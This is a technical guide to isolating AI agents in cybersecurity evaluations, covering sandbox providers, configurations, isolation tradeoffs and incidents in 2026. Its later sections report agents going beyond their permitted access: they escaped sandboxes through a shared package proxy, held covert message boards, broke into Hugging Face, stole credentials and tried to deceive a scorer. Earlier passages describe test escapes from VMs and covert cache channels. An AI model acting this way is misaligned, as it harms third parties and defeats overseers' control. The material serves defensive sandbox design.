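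The Kubernetes provider is for larger evaluations. Kubernetes distributes containers across a cluster of machines and starts or stops them as demand changes. UK AISI's *inspect k8s sandbox* cautions that the institute designed this provider around its own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it. METR uses Kubernetes for Hawk's production runs.

The Proxmox provider runs the agent in virtual machines, and UK AISI intends it for high-risk evaluations. It can't read Docker's configuration files, so moving an existing task to it takes some work even though the tools stay the same. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists other providers, including ones for Podman and for virtual machines in Amazon's cloud.

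Evaluators without their own machines can rent sandboxes. Meridian Labs publishes *Inspect Sandboxes*, a package that connects Inspect to two cloud services, Modal and Daytona. The Modal provider starts a new sandbox for every run. Only the Daytona provider can start several containers together, which the common setup of separate agent and target containers requires.

Inspect's "local" provider gives no isolation. The agent's commands run on the same machine as Inspect, under the same user account and in the same file system. They can read that user's documents, SSH keys (the files used for logging in to other machines) and, in most setups, the model credentials. The name is misleading because a task with sandbox="local" in its code looks sandboxed to a hurried reader. UK AISI recommends this provider only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. The outer sandbox then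 protects the host, but the agent can still reach the harness.

### An agent machine and a target machine

A network exercise needs at least two machines, one for the agent and one for it to test. The following Compose file defines two such machines for Inspect's Docker provider, with made-up image names.

```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: agent-tools:1.0
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
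    cpus: 2.0
    mem_limit: 2gb
    networks: [practice]
  target:
    image: practice-target:1.0
    init: true
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 1gb
    networks: [practice]
networks:
  practice:
    internal: true
```

Inspect sends the agent's commands to the container named "default". The "tail" command only keeps that container running between commands. The target doesn't need it if its image starts a web server or another service. Both containers join the network "practice", where the agent can reach the target by its name. The line "internal: true" lets the two containers connect to each other but gives them no route to the internet.

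Docker warns that containers on an internal network may still reach services on the host through the network's gateway address, so a builder should check which services accept connections from that network. The processor and memory limits keep a fuzzer from starving the host of either, but they don't limit disk space, which one agent described in the first section filled.

A builder can easily give the containers too much network access or too little. If both "networks" sections are left out, Docker puts the containers on a shared network with internet access. Setting "network_mode: none" on both containers stops them from reaching each other, so the agent can't attack the other container over the network. AISI's documentation has an example with an agent container and a "victim" container set up this way, which works for tasks where the harness passes files between them.

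The same file can also behave differently under another provider. On Hawk, METR's Kubernetes platform, a container with no network settings has no internet access, whereas Docker would give it access. If the file gives one container internet access, every other container in the sandbox gets it too, except those set to "none". Hawk therefore rejects a file that gives one container internet access and puts another only on an internal network, because the second would otherwise get internet access without warning.

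The flag shouldn't be in the agent's image. Inspect can copy files into a named container at the start of each run, so the evaluator can put the flag only on the target. A scorer can also run commands on the target after the run, so it could check whether the service is still running. This would help with the problem CAISI found, where agents earned points by crashing a server.

Version tags such as "1.0" don't guarantee that two runs use the same software, because a publisher can attach an old tag to a new image. AISI suggests specifying the image's digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. Someone then has to update the digest to receive security fixes.

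### How other frameworks arrange the same parts

Cybench is a collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. Its original runner gives the agent a Kali Linux container with the task's files and starts any vulnerable services in separate containers. The agent program runs in the same Kali container as the commands it executes, so the harness is not separated from the sandbox. A version of Cybench for Inspect runs the agent loop outside the sandbox. Two published Cybench scores may therefore come from quite different environments, even if the tasks are identical.

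CyberGym uses known flaws in real open-source programs. The agent receives the source code and usually a description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. It sends each attempt to a separate server, which runs the input on both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the program. The attempt succeeds if only the vulnerable version crashes. Running the repaired version rules out inputs that crash the program for unrelated reasons.

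This design is good for containment because the agent's container needs only one connection. The benchmark's standard setting also withholds the repaired program from the agent, but the easiest setting provides it. The study of local open-weight agents used a similar arrangement, with the drawbacks described in the first section.

ExploitGym, which also features in one of the 2026 incidents described later, is a benchmark for exploiting flaws. A working exploit takes control of the program it attacks, so attempts must run in an environment isolated at least as strongly as the agent's own container. It would be a serious mistake to treat the server that checks exploits as a harmless part of the harness, tempting as that is when a benchmark only requires crashes.

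CAI is an open-source framework for penetration testers, so it has to work on real systems as well as on exercises. By default, it executes the agent's commands on the machine where the user started it, much like Inspect's "local" option. The user can direct the commands to a container or a remote machine instead, and can interrupt the agent at any time. For anything beyond a quick trial, it would be wise to install CAI in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value. The agent could still reach the model's API key there, so the key should have a low spending limit and be one the user can cancel afterwards.

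| | Inspect | Cybench, original runner | CyberGym | CAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the loop runs | Outside the sandbox | In the agent's container | Wherever the chosen agent program runs it | On the user's machine |
| What holds the code | A container or virtual machine, depending on the provider | A Kali Linux container | The agent program's own sandbox; attempts run in containers on the server | The user's machine, unless the user selects a container or remote machine |
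| State between commands | Files stay; shell settings stay only with bash_session() | Files stay; each command gets a new shell | Depends on the agent program | Files stay; interactive programs can have sessions |
| Where the target sits | Usually in a second container or virtual machine | In the task's files or in separate containers | On the checking server, with the source code in the agent's sandbox | Anywhere the user's machine can reach |
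| Default network access | None with the generated Docker configuration | Open, unless the evaluator blocks it | Set by the agent program; it must reach the server | The same as the user's machine |
| How success is checked | By a scorer the task's author chooses, often a flag comparison | By comparing the submitted flag | The input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one | By the user's judgement, or by a flag in exercises |

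CAI and Inspect differ mainly because they serve different users. CAI is for penetration testers, who are present during the run, have permission to attack a particular client's systems and want the agent to use the tools already on the machine. Inspect is for evaluators, who may start hundreds of runs and look at them the next day. Running a tool like CAI unattended is risky because its defaults are designed for use with a person watching.

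### Common failures and how they show

Many runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's skill at security work. The command may never have run properly, and an evaluator who doesn't read the logs can't distinguish this from the model failing to solve the task.

Commands often time out because a program is waiting for input. An agent starts a debugger, a text editor or a remote login, which then waits for a keypress that the simple bash() tool can't send. In the log, the command uses up its whole time limit with little or no output, and the agent often runs it again. Inspect's bash_session() tool keeps one shell open between calls and, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*, can send it any text, including the answer to a password prompt. EnIGMA's interactive sessions solve the same problem for debuggers. Many programs also have an option that stops them from asking questions, which is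 simpler if the agent knows about it.

Slow commands look similar but need a different remedy. A ten-minute scan will never finish under a three-minute limit, but the agent can run it in the background, send its output to a file and check the file later. Inspect's bash() tool has a "background" setting for this, but the setting only adds advice to the tool's description, so a model that ignores the advice will keep hitting the limit.

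A command can time out because it is slow or because Docker has stopped responding. In the second case, the command might still be running, and Inspect may try it again. Retrying is harmless for a command that lists files. It can change the outcome if the command adds a user or submits an attempt to a server that limits the number of tries, so a tool's author should switch retries off for such commands. Providers can report which kind of timeout occurred, and UK AISI shows how a scorer can use this to count a slow program as a wrong answer but an unresponsive sandbox as a technical error.

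Lost session state is easier to recognise. The agent changes to a directory in one call, and in the next call the shell can't find a file that exists there. This happens because bash() opens a new shell each time, which loses the directory change. Environment variables (named settings that a shell passes to programs) and an activated Python environment are lost in the same way. Using full file paths or putting dependent commands into one call avoids most of these problems. With bash_session() the settings persist, but so does any damage to them, and the agent may need to restart the session after a program has left it unusable.

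Truncated output can be the hardest failure to spot because it raises no error. When a command's output exceeds Inspect's 10 MB limit, Inspect keeps only the end of the output and still counts the call as successful. If the open port was near the top of a long scan report, the agent will reasonably conclude that the port is closed. Truncation is a little easier to notice in structured data, since a JSON file without its beginning usually fails to parse. It is safer to write large results to a file and search it. This also keeps the results from filling the model's context, which was a problem for the shell agent in the Incalmo tests.

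When an agent calls a program that isn't installed, it gets the error "command not found". With internet access, the agent usually installs the program. Without it, the installation fails with an error about an unknown server name, and the agent may spend many turns trying other package sources or writing a replacement. If the evaluator supplies no configuration, Inspect's Docker provider uses a standard Python image that has no network scanner. The harness can read a file from a Docker container only if the container has a shell and the programs "timeout" and "tar", so a scorer that inspects a stripped-down target may fail even though the agent's own container works.

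On a machine without internet access, container images may be missing. Inspect's "--sandbox-prebuilt" option checks for all of them before the first run and stops with an error if any is absent. Some of Inspect's installation packages also lack the helper programs that it copies into sandboxes, so the evaluator has to download those in advance.

Leftover files are the most damaging of these failures because they can produce false successes. If a previous agent saved the flag or a working script on a shared disk, the next agent may find it and finish in two or three steps, so it is worth checking the log when an agent succeeds unusually fast after a series of failures. Other signs that earlier runs were not cleaned up are a port that is already in use or a disk that fills up over several days.

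A new sandbox for each run prevents most of this, but not where runs share storage on purpose. A Docker volume, which is storage that can outlive a container, may have a fixed name that every run reuses. Inspect now requires the evaluator to opt in to custom-named volumes through the same setting that permits writable host folders. The "local" option deletes only the temporary folder it creates for each run, so anything the agent wrote elsewhere on the user's disk remains. A target outside the sandbox, such as a test server that several runs attack, also keeps every account and file that earlier agents created unless someone resets it.

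An evaluator can find most of these problems by solving one task by hand through the agent's own tools before the first real run. Solving it in an administrator shell inside the container is less useful, because that shell has a different user, keeps its state and has no output limit. The evaluator should send each command through bash() with the same time limit the agent will have, then start a second run and check that the files from the first are gone.

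## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent from its host

Once a task works through the agent's own tools, the builder must still decide whether the sandbox is strong enough. Inspect makes it fairly easy to replace a container with a virtual machine, but the switch changes how much of the host the agent's code can reach, how many runs fit on one machine and which security tools still work.

### Following one system call

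Suppose the agent's script opens a file called notes.txt by making the openat system call. What happens next depends on which kernel receives the call.

When an agent in a container reads a file, the host's kernel receives the openat system call and checks it against the container's filter. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts 361 system calls that Docker's default filter allows unconditionally, including openat. The kernel then looks up the file name in the container's own view of the file system, checks that the agent's user account may read the file, and fetches the contents from the disk.

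A builder can harden a container by removing whatever the job doesn't need. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) gives a sample configuration with an ordinary user account, no Linux capabilities, a read-only system disk and limits on processor time, memory and temporary storage. These settings restrict what the agent's code can request from the host's kernel, but in a plain container that kernel still carries out every permitted request. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends stronger isolation for agent-generated code. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also advises that containers alone are a weak boundary.

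gVisor is a kernel written as an ordinary program. It intercepts openat before the host's kernel acts on it, and a component called the Sentry looks up the file and checks the permissions. The Sentry still needs the host's kernel to fetch data from the disk, but it runs under a filter of its own, which permitted 84 system calls in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests. Hostile code would normally have to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the host that those 84 calls can reach.

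In a microVM, the call goes to the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine, which does all the work that the host's kernel did for the container. If the contents of notes.txt aren't in the guest's memory yet, the guest kernel requests them from its virtual disk. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, simulates that disk and fetches the data. Firecracker is a monitor with very few simulated devices, and its filter permitted 55 system calls in the same tests. Kata Containers also uses small virtual machines but runs ordinary container images inside them, so a builder can often keep a task's existing images.

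A full virtual machine handles the call in the same way, but its monitor simulates much more of a computer, such as a display, USB ports and older hardware. Every simulated device is code on the host that processes data from the guest, and any of it may contain a flaw.

When the agent runs on a separate physical machine, that machine's kernel handles the call and reads from the machine's own disk. The evaluator's computer receives only what the harness collects over the connection between the two machines.

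| Isolation | Still shared with the host | Typical start-up | Overhead | Security work that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | The whole kernel and the hardware | Under a second | Very little | Raw-socket scans, debugging other users' processes, loading kernel modules, running Docker inside |
| gVisor | The host calls open to the Sentry, and the hardware | About a second or less | Noticeable for programs that make many system calls | Kernel research, work on devices, tools that need interfaces gVisor lacks |
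| MicroVM | The hypervisor, a few simulated devices and the hardware | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | Memory for a second kernel, some delay on disk and network | Work on graphics cards or USB devices, virtual machines inside the sandbox |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, many simulated devices and the hardware | Tens of seconds | Memory and disk for a complete operating system | Work on real hardware, unless the builder passes the device in |
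| Separate machine | Only the connections the builder leaves in place | Minutes, or longer with a reinstallation | A whole computer for each environment | Little, but resetting the machine between runs is slow |

The start-up times are rough orders of magnitude for a host that already has the images, so a builder should measure them on the actual machine. Firecracker's design target is 125 milliseconds from the start command to the guest's first program, with about 5 MB of memory for the monitor. Differences in start-up time matter mostly for short tasks. A 30-second start adds less than 0.1% to a 15-hour run like those on Zero Energy, but 25% to a two-minute exercise. An evaluator with thousands of short runs can keep a pool of already-started sandboxes, as the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox project does.

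gVisor slows some programs more than others. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same short data-analysis script 100 times in each sandbox and recorded the system calls that reached the host. About 1.3 million calls reached it from gVisor and fewer than 17,000 from Firecracker, because the microVM's guest kernel handles most calls itself. These totals don't measure safety, but they help explain why programs that make many system calls run slowly in gVisor. gVisor can therefore be a bad choice for fuzzing, since a fuzzer may start its target thousands of times a second.

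gVisor also imitates Linux incompletely. It returns an error for io_uring, an interface that some programs use for fast disk and network access, and a sandbox in the study contained 15 device files, compared with 268 in the container. It reports its kernel version as "4.19.0-gvisor". An agent that chose a test for that version would be testing a kernel that isn't really there.

A microVM lets an agent start its own containers, which is one of the awkward cases in the table of security tasks. University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* explains that an agent's Docker commands inside such a sandbox go to a separate copy of Docker in that virtual machine, so they can't touch the host's containers. Starting another virtual machine inside is harder. Willison (2026) asked Claude to try out a microVM tool in Anthropic's web-based coding environment, which was itself a Firecracker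 guest. The tool wouldn't start because the environment didn't support nested virtual machines, so Claude moved the tests to a different cloud service that did. That was harmless, but an agent under test shouldn't be able to work around a missing feature by moving its code to another machine.

### What a comparison of five sandbox products found

Researchers usually test an isolation design against attacks rather than compare it with other designs. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers and found that almost none made such comparisons on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study is therefore useful, although it is a preprint. They installed five sandbox products with default settings on one physical Linux server and examined six properties: how much of the host each product exposes, how much information about the host it reveals, whether an operator can add further protection, its history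 of published vulnerabilities, how quickly it adopts fixes, and how thoroughly its developers fuzz it.

The table gives part of what they measured. The 14 "risky features" are kernel functions, devices and files that earlier attacks relied on.

| Product (engine) | Kind | Different host calls under load | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, in 28 checks | Extra protections blocked, of 6 tested |
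|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b (Firecracker) | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| gVisor | Kernel as a program | 41 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Daytona (runc) | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

The microVMs did better in most columns. The container used more kinds of host calls than any other product and revealed details such as the processor model and disk serial numbers, which an agent could use to recognise the same host in a later run. Most of the blocked protections came from a single decision by Daytona's developers to start its containers in Docker's privileged mode. An operator who installed Daytona on their own server expecting an ordinary container would get much less isolation than they expected.

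Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the three kinds of engine are clearly separated on every architectural measure, but two of the microVM products had no fewer risky features than the container. These counts mean different things for each kind, because a kernel function reachable in a container belongs to the host's kernel, while one reachable in a microVM usually belongs to the guest's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also note that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable. The counts are more useful for comparing products of the same kind, such as e2b and arrakis, than for ranking microVMs against containers.

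The finding on updates may matter most to operators. When researchers had reported a flaw privately in advance, the engines' developers typically released a fix on the day the flaw became public. Products built on those engines took between 0 and more than 471 days to adopt new versions. When the study appeared in May 2026, the default version of Firecracker in the self-hosted edition of e2b had not changed for 399 days. Someone who picks e2b for the strength of Firecracker should therefore check which version it installs.

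Similar caution applies to the vulnerability records. libkrun had no published vulnerabilities, but its developers ran no fuzzer on it and no academic group had studied it, so this may only mean that nobody had looked for any. gVisor had a public fuzzer running continuously, but none of the three microVM engines did.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assume that one operator runs untrusted code on trusted machines. They exclude unpublished flaws, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and information leaks through shared processors. These limits are reasonable for an ordinary coding agent, but a frontier model doing security work may be able to find unpublished flaws, and the study can't show how long any of the five products would withstand such a model. They don't rank the products overall because operators will weigh the six properties differently.

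### Turning AISI's three axes into a decision

The sandboxing protocol that AISI published with its toolkit classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model gets and whether it can execute code. Host covers how well the sandbox stops the model from escaping or damaging the host machine. Network covers which outside systems the model can contact. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use the protocol to classify their scenario as T0.H2.N2, with one number for each axis.

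Separate grades make it harder to overlook a gap, such as open internet access from an otherwise strong virtual machine.

AISI wants the protocol to support case-by-case decisions between technical leads and the senior people responsible for the risk. A builder could apply the three axes in this order:

1. List the programs and privileges that the task needs. If a few fixed tools would do, leave out code execution.
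2. Rule out any isolation that would break those programs. If a program needs more privilege than a hardened container provides, move the job to a virtual machine instead of adding the privilege to the container. Administrator rights inside a virtual machine apply to the guest's kernel, not the host's.
3. Remove credentials, private data and unrelated work from the host. Then write down what an agent could still reach if it got out.
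4. Consider whether the agent could plausibly get out and whether the task gives it a reason to try. A hardened container may do for a weak model. A model with real skill in security needs a sandbox with its own kernel, and so does any run that executes a hostile program. A model that might find unknown flaws needs a machine that does nothing else.
5. Allow only the network connections that the task needs. If it needs the internet, count every system the agent can reach there as exposed.
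6. Name the person who accepts the remaining risk, and repeat the procedure when the model, the tools or the host changes.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as its models get more access. This is a good reason to remove credentials from the host even if the model has behaved well so far.

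How strongly to isolate the agent also depends on what users will tolerate. According to Willison, Anthropic runs code for its Claude.ai chat service in gVisor, gives its desktop product Cowork a full virtual machine, and confines its programming tool, Claude Code, with the operating system's own restrictions when it runs on a developer's computer. OpenAI made a similar choice for its coding agent, Codex. *Inside the Codex sandbox* says that many developers' laptops are customised environments that take work to reproduce in a container, so Codex runs commands on the laptop itself. By default, these commands can change files only in the project folder and can't use the network, but they can read most other files on the machine, possibly including stored keys. That level of isolation may be acceptable for a programmer who is present and wants help with a familiar project, but it is a poor starting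 point for security testing, where the agent often runs programs from an untrusted source.

### Three jobs

The procedure gives quite different results for an easy exercise, a search for kernel bugs, and a test of a frontier model with reduced safeguards.

| Job | Tooling | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's capture-the-flag task | Shell and Python, ordinary user account | Hardened container for a weak model, gVisor or a microVM for a strong one | The target only |
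| Kernel bug research | Compilers, debuggers and fuzzers, full control of the target machine | One virtual machine for the agent and another for the target, on a dedicated host | The target only |
| Frontier model with reduced safeguards | Whatever the test is meant to measure | A microVM for each run, on physical machines used for nothing else | A closed network with no route out |

A beginner's task might ask the agent to find a flag on a badly configured website. The following settings could replace those of the agent's container in the earlier Compose file:

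```yaml
  default:
    image: agent-tools:1.0
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    user: "1000:1000"
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    pids_limit: 256
    cpus: 1.0
    mem_limit: 1gb
    networks: [practice]
```

The "user" line gives the agent an ordinary account. The next two lines remove all Linux capabilities and stop programs from gaining new privileges when they start. The "pids_limit" line caps the number of processes so a runaway script can't fill the host with copies of itself. If gVisor is installed and registered with Docker, adding the line "runtime: runsc" starts the same container under gVisor. The builder should then repeat the test by hand, checking especially whether the agent can still find the target by name.

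The sandbox should be strong enough for the model's abilities, even when the task is easy. A frontier model that fails to find the flag in the intended way still has all the skills it would have in a harder test. Isolation should also depend on what is stored on the host. An evaluator who keeps client data or cloud credentials on a laptop should run even the simplest agent in a separate virtual machine on it.

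An agent doing kernel research shouldn't run the target kernel in a container, because a kernel crash would also crash the host. gVisor is also unsuitable, since the agent would be studying gVisor instead of Linux. The target kernel needs its own virtual machine, which the agent can crash and restart as often as needed. A microVM is enough for a bug in memory management, but a bug in a graphics driver may require a full virtual machine or real hardware.

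The agent could start these target machines inside its own virtual machine, but nesting exposes more of the host's virtualisation software to the agent. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, arrakis came last on reachable features, partly because its default image allowed nesting. It is safer for the harness to start the target next to the agent's machine and give the agent a few commands for restarting it.

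An agent doing security testing may find an unknown flaw in the target's kernel, and if the host runs the same kernel, the flaw may exist there too. Babcock and colleagues advise using dissimilar barriers, which here means that the isolation shouldn't rest entirely on the code the agent is testing. A builder could put the agent on a dedicated machine with nothing of value on it and keep the harness on a different one.

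For the frontier model, the builder should assume that the agent could escape from the microVM, and plan for it. The physical machine should hold no credentials, serve no other users and have no route to the organisation's internal systems. The harness should run on a different machine. Someone should reinstall the physical machine from a trusted copy between batches, because a program that took over the host could survive the removal of the microVM.

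Putting several runs on one such machine saves money but weakens the separation between them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs to exchange test secrets, and that they did so through their shared processor, without a network link or shared files. In most of these tests OpenAI had told the agents which channel to use or how to use it, and most of the channels were slow. The tests are therefore weak evidence of whether agents would do this unprompted. But they show that cutting the network doesn't prevent every kind of communication, so an evaluator who needs two runs to be independent should put them on different machines.

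### Whether any sandbox is enough

After the incidents of summer 2026, security specialists disagreed about what had failed. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of Coder, blames a poorly built sandbox. It argues that a properly configured one would have led to a very different outcome when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 with the right harness could do the same in most networks. He says the event surprised people only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder.

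The TechRadar article proposes measuring sandboxes with a taxonomy from March 2026 that scores seven layers of defence, from isolation of the computer to the audit log. A layer scores 1 for strength if the code inside can ignore the restriction, 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly. A builder could use these scores to find careless gaps. But they measure only the kind of enforcement, so two sandboxes could both score 3 even if one runs on a kernel with an undiscovered flaw.

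Two tests from 2026 suggest that configuration is a large part of the problem but not all of it. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that frontier models could escape badly configured containers in SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and AISI, but did not solve its harder kernel-level tasks. Five months later, Dinaburg reported that a specialised OpenAI model he had asked to escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine did so three times, including after he had fully updated the machine.

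Dinaburg's test involved one person's machine and one kind of virtual machine, and he wanted the model to succeed. It doesn't show how often an agent with another task would attempt an escape, but it undermines the assumption that a standard, up-to-date virtual machine will contain a skilled agent that tries to escape.

One response is to expose less code. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes Dinaburg's view that even a display adds code an agent could attack. A reader there adds that a maintainer of QEMU, the software that simulated the virtual machine, traced one of the flaws to a feature only very old versions of Windows needed, and thought the feature should be retired. Another reader quotes Dinaburg's result for Firecracker, which has far fewer features. The model crashed the host but did not escape, though Dinaburg thought it might have with more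 time. This is encouraging evidence for small virtual machine monitors, but it comes from a single trial, and even a small monitor can contain a serious flaw.

The usual defense against undiscovered flaws is to use several layers of isolation. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's, in addition to restricting access to files, the network and secrets. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers around its agent sandboxes: the hypervisor, the network, a private copy of Docker, the project folder and a proxy that holds credentials. SandboxEscapeBench runs its containers inside virtual machines, so an agent that escapes its container is still confined.

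Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Running a container inside a virtual machine puts a second kernel and a hypervisor between the agent and the host. But two containers side by side depend on the same kernel, and two virtual machines on one computer depend on the same processor. OpenAI tested its layers by giving an agent full control of the machine hosting it, as if the inner layers had failed, and checking whether the agent could still reach the internet. Any builder who claims to have several layers could run a similar test.

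James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks sandboxes can improve. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says his group has published designs for new software and hardware that would make escapes harder. He also points out that the public can't fully check what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies have an understandable reason to keep the details of their sandboxes private, but secrecy means fewer people look for mistakes in them.

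Others would rely on disconnection. One of Schneier's readers argues that virtual machines were never meant as a security boundary and that anyone who wants real isolation should use a separate computer with few or no connections. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a speech in which the entrepreneur Erik Vaughan stresses that an "internet off" software setting on a shared cloud machine is not an air gap, which has no physical connection. In his view, OpenAI had only the setting. He would physically disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives, such as power grids and water supplies, and leave everything else online.

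A disconnected machine is a strong option for the kernel and frontier-model jobs above, because the evaluator can install all the tools beforehand. It is much less practical for an agent that has to download dependencies, research new vulnerabilities or test a client's live website. Another of Schneier's readers says that an environment that allows outside research isn't a secure sandbox. That definition may be right, but it means many security jobs would have to run without a secure sandbox.

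In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes how agents in separate sandboxes can influence one another through shared resources, a problem that stronger isolation of each agent wouldn't solve. He points to OpenAI's agents, which ran in separate sandboxes but shared a cache of software packages. The agents found that they could leave instructions for one another in the cache, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green compares this to a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and warns that personal agents connected by email or shared documents would create the same conditions.

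The cache was a service that the agents were supposed to use. A stronger hypervisor would have left this channel open, and so would a separate computer for each agent if they had all shared the cache. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, makes a related distinction between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. For example, a sandbox can restrict an agent to a single booking service, but it can't determine whose reservation the agent is allowed to change.

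## Cases from 2026 in which agents under test reached real systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that agents in security tests had acted against real systems outside the test. In OpenAI's case, which involved the shared package cache that Green describes, the agents defeated a technical control. In the cases at the testing firm Irregular, a configuration mistake had left the internet open. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. The Record also treats OpenAI's case as a sandbox escape and the Irregular cases as misconfiguration.

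### OpenAI's package proxy

OpenAI ran its security evaluations in an environment it believed was closed. According to its technical report on the incident, each run had its own container with tools such as a shell and Python, and the network controls were outside the container. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from the internet for machines without direct access. OpenAI used JFrog's Artifactory as the proxy and hosted it on its own research network.

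The containers had no direct connection to the internet or to each other, but Artifactory gave them an indirect route to both. It could reach the internet, so an agent that made it fetch something other than a package would have internet access too. The runs also shared Artifactory, and many used the same login, which let an agent store a file where agents in other runs could find it.

Agents found these routes during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open. It failed to make Artifactory fetch them, but wrote a file to the proxy while trying. On 12 May, another agent was missing a database file and left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began to add their own, using the proxy as a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet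 through Artifactory, partly with information from the board.

At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. A second warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported port scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

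By then the agents had administrator rights over Artifactory. Their heavy use of it caused an outage late on 4 July, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and reported the flaw to JFrog. Security evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the message board and its significance. Some people in the company had therefore seen both problems, but those deciding whether to restart the tests did not have all the relevant information.

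### From the proxy to Hugging Face

The repair held for less than two days. The main events after it were these, with times in UTC:

- 8 July: Agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. One started a new message board by writing its messages into folder names.
- 9 July: Two agents gained root, meaning full administrator rights, on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. An agent also took control of a customer's CyberGym application on the cloud service Modal.
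- 10 July: An agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- 11 July: Agents obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production servers and ran their first commands there.
- 12 July: Less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of several clusters.
- 13 July: Agents copied private source code from Hugging Face. Others stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its logins.
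- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- 19 July: A monitoring alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face incident and informed the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

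Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one production machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They took credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also copied a private CyberGym dataset and stored stolen material in somebody's account at another storage service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

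On 19 July, the agents did more damage inside OpenAI. The first alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 entries in a store of secrets, gained root access to a host machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the activity finally triggered the response.

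On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the research sandboxes' outbound connections, and required every research workload to run in a microVM. It later removed Artifactory from the research environment, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model that carried out most of the attack. This was an internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

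### What OpenAI's agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Some association is expected because an agent that has finished its task doesn't need help. A task that no model has solved may also still be solvable, although the benchmark's makers had said that some tasks might be impossible. But the size of the difference strongly suggests that the attack depended on the tasks these models were given. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

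METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied three people for an independent investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. One coordinating agent sent an estimated 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

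The two investigations disagree somewhat about the motive. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's own scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and gained nothing from the attack on Hugging Face.

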